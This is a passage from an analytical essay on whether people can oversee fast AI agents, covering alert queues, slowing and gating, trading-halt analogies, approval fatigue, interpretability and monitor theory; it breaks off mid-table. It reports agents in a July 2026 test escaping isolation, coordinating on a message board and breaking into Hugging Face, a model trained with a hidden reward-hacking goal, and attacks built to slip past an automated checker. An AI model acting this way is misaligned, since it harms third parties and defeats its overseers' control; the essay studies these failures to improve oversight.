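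The reviewers would also rarely see real harm. If ten of the 10 million runs are harmful and the monitor catches nine, then nine of the day's 10,009 alerts are real. A reviewer who handles 48 alerts a day would see a real one about every 23 days. Staying alert would be hard, and if a tired reviewer dismisses a real alert, the work of all the earlier stages is wasted.

Adding another automated stage greatly reduces the number of alerts people have to review. If an investigator model re-examines the 10,009 alerts, dismisses 99 percent of the false ones, and keeps 90 percent of the real ones, people get 100 false alerts and about eight real ones, which two or three reviewers can handle. But the system then misses about two of the ten harmful runs instead of one. The calculation also assumes that the investigator doesn't make the same mistakes as the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues found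 some support for combining different methods, since their probes seemed to pick up signals that their separate classifiers missed.

The number of false alarms depends on the number of runs, not their speed. False alarms can still break the timing condition, because alerts queue for review. In the example with 10,000 alerts, about 417 arrive every hour. If reviewers work from nine to five, an alert at six in the evening waits at least 15 hours for review. A company can lower the alert threshold to catch more harm, but unless it hires more reviewers, it may catch everything later.

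OpenAI's March figures suggest a low alert rate is possible. A thousand alerts in tens of millions of runs over five months is less than one per 10,000 runs, or about seven a day. The rate alone doesn't show whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed misbehavior.

### The July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Instead they communicated through an improvised message board, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only for internal research. OpenAI gives this sequence of events, with times in UTC:

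| Date | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment | Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Another alert followed the failure of an internal server | Staff found that the server was compromised and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet and started a new message board | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
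| July 11, 16:07 | An agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| July 11–13 | Agents took credentials, private data and code from Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37 |
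| July 20 | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

The agents worked fast. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). According to METR, more than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within hours of the first message on the main board. Around 1,200 agents eventually took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They went from a first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

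But OpenAI took almost eight days from that first command to raise the alert that led to the discovery, and speed explains little of this. The earliest alert in the table came two weeks before the intrusion. It reached the right people, and they identified the improvised message board, but OpenAI writes that the significance of the communication between agents was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. In the timing condition, *h* was a generous 14 days, but *u* was longer still.

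The other failure was that OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought of its internal coding agents but had not extended this to research workloads such as the hacking tests. The assumption that monitoring covers a model's actions was therefore false for the model most responsible, and it would have been false even if that model had been slow.

Overseers could also have coped with the volume of activity. If the 70,000 messages on the board averaged 50 words, they came to 3.5 million words, which take about 245 hours to read. Two people at a time, working in shifts around the clock, could have read them in about the five days the activity lasted, although long files would have added to the work. Sampling would have worked too, because a random 1 percent of the agents' logs would have had a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one of the 700 attackers (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰). That sample would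 have contained several hundred very long logs, so in practice a program would have had to read them first.

If the agents had been ten times slower and people had responded to the same signs in the same way, the intrusion would have taken weeks, and Hugging Face, which discovered it independently, might have cut it short. OpenAI would probably not have noticed any sooner, because its July 19 alert came from the agents' subsequent activity on OpenAI's own systems, which would also have happened later.

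Speed mattered more once people had begun to react. On July 19, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In the first two hours and 40 minutes, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services. Slower agents would have read fewer secrets in that time. Early on July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board only 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak of internal information from the company. If that leak had been the first sign, an alert that took 30 minutes would have come too late to prevent the posting.

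It was not the first sign, so OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have been fast enough. The company says the system would have caught the initial relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. With *h* above 24 hours and about an hour for the alert and decision, the timing condition would have held easily. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing how the incident unfolded, and the next one may start with signs nobody has thought to look for. An early page also doesn't guarantee a good decision. The staff who answered the June 27 alert had enough time, but they let the test continue.

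## Does slowing or pausing a system make it easier to oversee?

An operator can give supervisors more time in several ways, which have different effects. For the file-tidying agent, the operator can make every token take longer (slowed execution), or let the agent compute at full speed but carry out at most, say, twenty commands an hour (a rate limit). A gate could hold only the deletions. A pause stops the whole run and saves its state, so people can decide later whether to resume it.

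Limiting how often an agent can issue commands makes its actions easier to follow, but may not make its reasoning easier to follow. With a limit of twenty commands an hour, an agent generating 100 tokens a second can write 18,000 tokens in the three minutes between commands.

In public debates about AI, a "pause" usually means slowing the development of new models, which is different from all four. A country that stopped training new models could still run its existing ones as fast as its chips allow.

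### How much slower is slow enough?

Suppose an agent has shown a first sign of trouble. Before it does lasting harm, it needs 2 minutes of its own computing and spends another 30 seconds waiting for an outside server. Slowing the model by a factor *k* stretches only the computing, so the time from sign to harm is

*h* = *kc* + *e*

where *c* is the model's computing time and *e* the outside delay. A supervisor who needs 30 minutes to notice, understand and act has enough time only if 2*k* + 0.5 is at least 30, so *k* must be at least 14.75. If better tools cut the supervisor's response to 10 minutes, a slowdown of 4.75 is enough.

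Slowing a system by a factor of 14.75 turns an hour of computing into almost fifteen hours. The operator has to slow every run, because nobody knows in advance which one will go wrong. If a program can detect the first sign of trouble, it makes more sense to pause the run at that moment, which gives people as long as they like to respond and doesn't delay the other runs. Constant slowing is therefore useful mainly when only a person can spot the sign. After an alert, slowing a run can also be better than pausing it if a sudden stop would be dangerous, such as when an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database.

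### When no slowdown is enough

Slowing fails if the first visible sign is the harmful act itself. Suppose the agent emails the contracts to a stranger and nothing it did beforehand looked odd. Then *c* is zero, and multiplying it by 15 or 15,000 makes no difference. The email leaves later, but the supervisor gets no more warning. A gate on outgoing mail would work here, provided whoever checks the email recognizes the problem. An agent with bad aims would have reason to make its preparations look innocent, so a control argument shouldn't rest on this case being rare.

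Slowing also fails if the operator runs more copies to make up for the lost output. Suppose a company slows its agents fifteenfold and runs fifteen times as many. Each run leaves about 30 minutes between the first warning sign and the harm, but together the agents still produce as much text and as many alerts per hour as before. If seven alerts arrive every hour and each takes ten minutes to handle, a lone supervisor falls ten minutes further behind every hour. After about two hours, new alerts wait more than 20 minutes, so the response comes too late. Slowing the agents thirtyfold and running thirty times as many only delays this to about five hours. If the company instead slows its agents fifteenfold without adding copies, it gets about one alert every two hours, which one person can easily handle.

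### When trading outran the traders

Financial firms faced this problem years before AI companies did. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered much of the loss the same afternoon. Regulators traced this "flash crash" to an investor selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

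The program's rate limit was badly chosen. It was a share of the market's activity, so the program could sell faster as trading increased, and its own sales counted toward the total. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes. According to the regulators' joint report, the same investor had earlier taken more than five hours to complete the first 75,000 contracts of a similar sale, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. An operator who limits an AI agent to a percentage of a network's traffic would make the same mistake.

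At 2:45:28 that afternoon, software at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). Prices then stabilized and began to recover, although the selling program kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out the cause of a crash, so the pause more likely helped by giving buyers' orders time to arrive. It is evidence that a short automatic stop can interrupt a price spiral, but not that it lets people understand one.

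*The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed records of E-mini trades, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 crash and traded that day much as they had on the previous three. By contrast, over 80 percent of American retail financial advisers in a June 2010 survey blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". An instruction that ignored price triggered the crash, though a slower market might still have fallen less abruptly.

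Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had a different kind of failure on August 1, 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened, old code on that server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. It made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

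Speed made this worse. If the losses had grown in proportion to the orders, a server running at a tenth of the speed would have lost about $46 million in the same time. But between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account held positions from several sources. The monitoring tool had no automatic alarms, didn't show the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which triggered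 the old code there too.

An automatic check that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it could have stopped the trading early, even if nobody yet understood the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account involved but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. For a person to diagnose the fault first and still stop the trading as early, the system would have had to run far more slowly.

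### Did halts and delays work?

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The existing market-wide halts had not been triggered during the flash crash on May 6, according to the regulators' report, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

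The evidence on halts is mixed. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compared trading after halts in individual shares with trading after similar price moves that had not led to a halt. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230 percent higher and volatility 50 to 115 percent higher than in the comparison cases. Exchanges tend to halt a share when there is important news about it, and the comparison may not fully correct for that. Still, the result counts against the idea that a break by itself calms people down.

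A trading halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to prevent, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading across the market for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Both limits were reached on January 4 and again on January 7, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Because the two limits were so close, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. An AI agent that could predict when its overseers would pause it might have a similar incentive to act before the pause.

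Halting one part of a connected system can disrupt the rest. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts on 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. The halts made it hard for traders to value funds that held the halted securities, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Pausing one of several cooperating AI agents could likewise leave the others working with outdated information.

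Some exchanges use a "speed bump", a tiny delay on incoming orders. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second so that the fastest traders can't exploit prices it has not yet updated. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three thousandths of a second for some orders but not others. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, 2017) found that this protected traders who posted prices on Alpha but raised costs elsewhere. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence of an effect on trading costs across the whole market. Both delays are too short for a person to act. They change which machine acts first, so we would learn little about human oversight even if they clearly succeeded.

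European regulators mainly tried to make supervisors faster. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event and to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately ("kill functionality"). OpenAI's 30-minute target for an alert is 360 times longer. The comparison is a little unfair, because a program can check a price or a position against a number, while recognizing an agent's misconduct may take a long investigation. A five-second alert alone would not have saved Knight, whose senior staff saw the trouble at the opening but did not understand it.

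### Asking a person every time

Most AI agents can't do much harm by thinking, so checking their actions before they run is usually less burdensome than slowing everything down. For a long time, the standard check in coding agents was a prompt asking the user to approve each command. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people use these prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code.

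Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 percent by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. But Anthropic also tested users' attention directly, by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

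The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual about what broke. They also knew they were in an evaluation, though not what it measured, which might have made them more careful. Even if real users did several times better, they would still miss a large share of dangerous commands.

More approval prompts can lead to less scrutiny because users, like the people who review alerts, have limited time. A developer who can spare 20 minutes a day for 200 prompts has six seconds for each. Dangerous commands are also rare, so a user who approves everything unread is nearly always right and doesn't learn from experience to look more carefully.

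More time doesn't necessarily fix this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Yet the median time from proposal to review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the later half, though the proposals probably spent most of that time in a queue. Over the same period, reviewers did not become more lenient toward code written by people, but Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), notes that the shift may be small, at a quarter of a standard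 deviation.

One alternative is to ask people for approval less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Requiring approval for only those actions would reduce a thousand prompts to eight, and the developer with 20 minutes could spend two and a half minutes on each. However, an AI model judged which actions were irreversible, and it saw each action in isolation, even though a series of reversible actions can have an irreversible result.

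Anthropic's "auto mode" uses such a selective gate, with a program as the checker. The agent can read files and edit those within the project without a check. Most other actions go to a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A fast first stage sends doubtful actions to a second stage that reasons before it decides. In early tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had approved the action, an error that more time would not necessarily have corrected.

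In the test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. This is strong evidence that an automated checker catches obvious dangers better than a tired person does, even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It's weaker evidence about an agent that deliberately disguises what it does. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built attacks to get past the checker, and after improvements the checker still missed 7 percent of them. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

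People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, newer users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

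That may be a sensible use of attention, but not all the interruptions are safety checks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also prevents harm only if the user notices the problem before the command runs. Users seem to look harder at larger decisions, since they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but users can still change the plan at that stage.

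### Proposals to cap speed

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposed capping computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system. He would enforce the caps partly through security features built into chips. His main purpose is to prevent AI that exceeds people across the board, and human supervision of individual runs is secondary.

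AI would still work faster than humans under the running cap. A model needs roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses. If it uses a trillion weights, the cap allows about 50 million tokens per second, enough to run 500,000 copies at 100 tokens per second each. Reading their output as it appeared would take more than nine million people. The cap limits total output but would do little to lengthen the time between the first warning sign and the harm in any one run.

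One person could follow a run limited to about 5 tokens a second. For the same model, that is around 10¹³ operations per second, less than a single gaming card can perform. Inspectors couldn't find every computer capable of running a model faster than people read, so a limit at reading speed would have to rely on rules for particular companies or uses. A limit of 10²⁰ operations per second would be easier to enforce, because reaching it takes something like 100,000 advanced chips, and inspectors could plausibly find a data center of that size.

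In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discussed a related idea, "stunting", in which a developer runs an AI on slow hardware or with little memory, or restricts the information it receives. Bostrom argued that a system stunted too little might still be clever enough to find a way around its limits, while one stunted too much would be no more useful than ordinary software. A limit imposed by slow hardware also disappears if the system moves itself to a faster machine, or if somebody steals it and runs it on one.

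Competition makes voluntary limits hard to keep. Chipmakers and AI companies already sell speed as a feature, and a company that ran its agents fifteen times slower would lose customers to one that didn't. Slowness can also do harm, as when an airbag inflates too late. If an attacker's agents break into a network within hours, a defender whose agents need days to respond gains little from having agents that are easier to supervise. These objections apply more strongly to slowing everything than to gates on irreversible actions, which delay only a small part of the work.

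### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit decisions, policing and critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

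The article does not mention speed, and it sets no maximum running rate and no deadline for alerts, unlike the rule for trading firms. It does require oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A regulator could reasonably argue that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system that causes harm before they can react. But the article leaves developers and users to work out how much time people need to react, and whether to provide it through slower runs, gates or faster alerts.

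Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is unlikely to be enough for someone facing their two-hundredth approval request of the day. A developer could nominally meet the requirement by putting a warning in the manual, but sending fewer requests would probably help more.

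## What does inspecting every step reveal?

Suppose an overseer has as much time as she likes and a complete record of a run, including every number the model computed. She then has time and access, two of the four conditions of oversight. How much would they help her understand the run?

In section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagines a machine whose structure makes it think and perceive, enlarged until a person can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that push one another", and never anything to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to something without parts, and not to a machine.

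According to *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, the mill adds no premise to the argument. It only illustrates that a mechanical explanation can appeal to nothing but the sizes, shapes and motions of parts. Commentators disagree about why Leibniz thought these could not explain perception. On one reading, he argues that we cannot conceive how parts pushing one another could add up to a perception. That argument would be weak, since better concepts might let us conceive it, and Leibniz himself wrote in 1702 that failing to conceive something does not prove it impossible. On another reading, he argues that a machine cannot perceive because a perception unites many things in a single state and a machine is always a collection of parts.

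An overseer can leave that dispute open, because she wants to know what the machine is doing and whether to stop it. The mill is an awkward example for Leibniz here, because a visitor who knows about gears and grain can work out from the moving parts that it makes flour. She has to know which parts belong together and what passes between them, so looking at one cog isn't enough. Leibniz's argument therefore doesn't show that inspection can't explain behavior, but it is a fair warning that somebody can see every part and still lack the explanation.

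### The size of the record

A language model has far more parts than a mill. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each passes on 8,192 numbers per token, for a total of 655,360. The record for 1,000 tokens, about a page and a half of text, would contain about 655 million numbers. An overseer who read one number per second would need about 21 years without breaks, or about 88 years of 40-hour weeks.

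This counts only what each layer passes on. A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion weights and multiplies by nearly all of them for every token. At one multiplication per second, checking them would take more than 2,000 years per token. Slowing the model doesn't help, because the record is equally long at any speed.

Interpreting the numbers is harder than getting through them all, since a computer can scan 655 million numbers in about a second. If the overseer learns that the 3,000th number in layer 41 was 2.7 when the agent wrote "delete", she still doesn't know whether 2.7 is high or low for that position, or whether it has anything to do with deleting.

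### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a biologists' joke about this problem from a 2002 article by Yuri Lazebnik. In the joke, an engineer who wants to understand a radio traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram. A biologist gets a hundred radios, snips one transistor out of each, and reports that the radios make a peculiar, statistically significant buzzing noise.

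Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a chip the way neuroscientists study an animal's brain. They chose the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers such as the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope, mapped how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. No neuroscientist has data this good on a brain. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors.

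Jonas and Kording also knew what a good answer would look like. Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, like the one that adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead toward that description.

In one experiment, researchers removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The other 385 mattered for only some of the games. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two digits, that the games use differently, but a careless researcher could have concluded that some were specific to Donkey Kong. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although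 the chip has only one physical type. The methods found real structure in the data, but nothing like the textbook account of how the chip works.

The comparison with brains and neural networks is open to objections. Jonas and Kording concede that video games were a blunt way to probe the chip, and that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. AI researchers can run the equivalent test by giving a model thousands of prompts that differ in one word. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* objects that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarized as a hierarchy of modules, as a chip can. Nobody designed the modules of a trained neural network either. That makes the chip a doubtful stand-in, but it doesn't make an overseer's job easier, because the tidy account they are looking for may not exist.

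The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are a better test of these methods than a chip, because they have more in common with brains and researchers can check any explanation by experiment. She cites studies of such networks in which a unit's strong response to one kind of input was a poor guide to its importance for the task. Her view of complete records is close to that of Jonas and Kording. She writes that recording technology "was never the only bottleneck".

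*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) instead attributes the chip study's failure to the lack of a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. It argues that AI interpretability researchers are now repeating the mistake by mapping correlations in systems for which nobody has such a theory. This criticism fits some of the field, but it fits less well where researchers predict what a specific change inside the model will do to its output and then make the change.

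### From activations to features

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The obvious parts to study were the model's neurons, the units inside each layer that each compute one number. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a second network to imitate the first one's neurons using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. In simplified form:

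*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*

Here *x* is a list of numbers from the original model, each *d* is a fixed list of numbers for one feature, each *f* is how active that feature is (usually zero), and *e* is what the features don't capture. A researcher names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might make the model more likely to name a capital city.

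The next step is to trace how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later ones, up to the token the model produces. This gives a map called an attribution graph. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. If the model was using the Texas step, replacing it should change the answer. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

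Removing a transistor from the 6502 was also an intervention, but Jonas and Kording had no map they could use to predict which game would fail. The attribution graph predicted a particular wrong answer, and the model gave it. This is much better evidence that the map describes something the model does.

The method can also find evidence of a hidden goal. Researchers had trained one version of the model to pursue the hidden goal of getting high scores from the flawed automated systems that grade answers during training. Those systems' known biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Features for the biases were active in every conversation with a user, whatever its subject. However, the investigators knew there was a hidden goal to find, while an overseer usually won't know whether one exists.

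### Hours per prompt

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. With a trained eye, they could sometimes spot a key mechanism in under ten minutes. They usually had a clear overall picture within one to two hours, but needed more time to verify it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, puts the human effort at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

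A graph like the one for "Austin" explains the choice of one token. If each token took an hour and a half to explain, explaining all 10,000 tokens of an agent's run would take 15,000 hours, about seven and a half years of full-time work, and most of the attempts would fail. Nobody would need to explain every token, and for the agent that deleted "scans_old", one graph of the deletion command might be enough. But the text leading up to that command would be thousands of words long, and even an hour or two is longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its staff to decide whether an alert is false.

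Even a successful graph covers only a small part of what the model computed. It takes as given how the model moved information between positions in the text, so it can't explain why the model looked at one file name and ignored another. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss the computation that matters for safety.

A clean result is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. Her method detects such an aim one time in four and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7 percent (0.075 ÷ 0.975). To get it below 1 percent, she would need a method that detects the aim more than nine times in ten.

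### What automation had changed by late 2026

In 2025, people did much of the slow work, such as grouping features and interpreting the graph, but by late 2026 programs could do a lot of it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the words must have carried much of the information.

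Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The translations revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but didn't write that it did. On a benchmark where AI agents must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the translations did better than agents with other tools.

The weakness is that training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the numbers, but does not directly reward descriptions that are true or clear to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main findings by other methods. An overseer would have to do the same before acting on a surprising translation. The overseer would also need help with the reading. If the program wrote 100 words about each token, a run of 10,000 tokens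 would yield a million words, which would take a person about 70 hours to read, so another program would have to read most of them.

Tools that need less computation give less detail. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which uses one fixed table of numbers per layer to identify the concepts a model is representing there. In their preliminary tests, it detected the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. It takes little computation to apply, like the simple classifiers that already monitor activations during a run.

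Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire think neural networks are easier to interpret than they seemed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that the neurons Anthropic's team had worked around are mostly inactive, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. AI agents write the descriptions, and the researchers test them in several ways, such as checking whether they can be used to predict when a neuron will respond. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, writes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and attributes much of the earlier pessimism to weak tools and to design flaws in an early image model. In versions without those flaws, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

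Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, overseers could study a model directly instead of through an imperfect imitation of it. But Jonas and Kording knew exactly what every transistor in the 6502 did, so understanding each part was not their difficulty. The Goodfire descriptions are more useful than a transistor's specification because they include a neuron's role in the circuits around it. An overseer still needs to know how thousands of these roles combined to produce one command.

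Two leading interpretability teams no longer treat a complete account of a model as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. One reason is a concern that newer models' written reasoning reveals less of what they do.

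Neither team says that full understanding is impossible, and urgent problems would draw researchers away from even a promising long-term project. Still, their choices suggest that in the next year or two an overseer may get an answer to a narrow question, such as whether the model took a situation for a test, but is unlikely to get a complete explanation of a long run.

### What a monitor can enforce

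Even if interpretability let an overseer understand every step as it happened, some rules would still be logically impossible to enforce by watching.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered a monitor that observes a single run, bases its decisions only on what has happened so far, and can intervene only by stopping the run. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, after which no continuation could undo the violation. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, even when they have nothing to do with danger.

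"Send no messages after opening the salary file" is a safety property. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened the file. Once the agent has opened it, the monitor stops the run at the next attempt to send anything.

No finite record can prove that an agent has broken the rule "Every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer," because even after a year of silence, the answer might still come tomorrow. The company can make violations visible by adding a seven-day deadline, but stopping the agent just before the deadline won't get the customer an answer.

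Schneider's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor must also recognize the events that the rule mentions. For example, "Never delete the only copy of a signed contract" is also a safety property, but a monitor that sees only the command to delete "scans_old" can't enforce it.

A monitor that can alter actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the run, as Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies* (2009). Suppose an agent transfers money under a rule that a matching deposit must eventually follow every withdrawal. A monitor that can only stop the run must either allow the withdrawal and risk the run ending before the deposit, or stop the run and block honest transfers too. A monitor that can alter actions can hold the withdrawal back and let the agent continue as if it had gone through. It releases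 both transactions once the agent makes the deposit, so no money moves if the deposit never comes.

This goes further than a gate, which makes the agent wait, but it leaves the agent working for a while with false information about the accounts. The method also fails when the agent needs the real result of an action before it can continue, such as the contents of a file or a stranger's reply to an email.

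### Rules about more than one run

Some rules can't be checked against a single run, however completely an overseer records and understands it. Clarkson and Schneider set out the theory in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A hyperproperty is a rule that a whole set of runs obeys or breaks, while an ordinary property can be checked one run at a time. The standard example of a hyperproperty is the rule that a secret must not influence an output.

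Suppose a company asks an agent to recommend a price for a contract. The agent's folder also contains a rival's confidential bid, which it must not use. Two agents might behave like this:

| Rival's secret bid | Agent A recommends | Agent B recommends |
|---|---|---|
| $95,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
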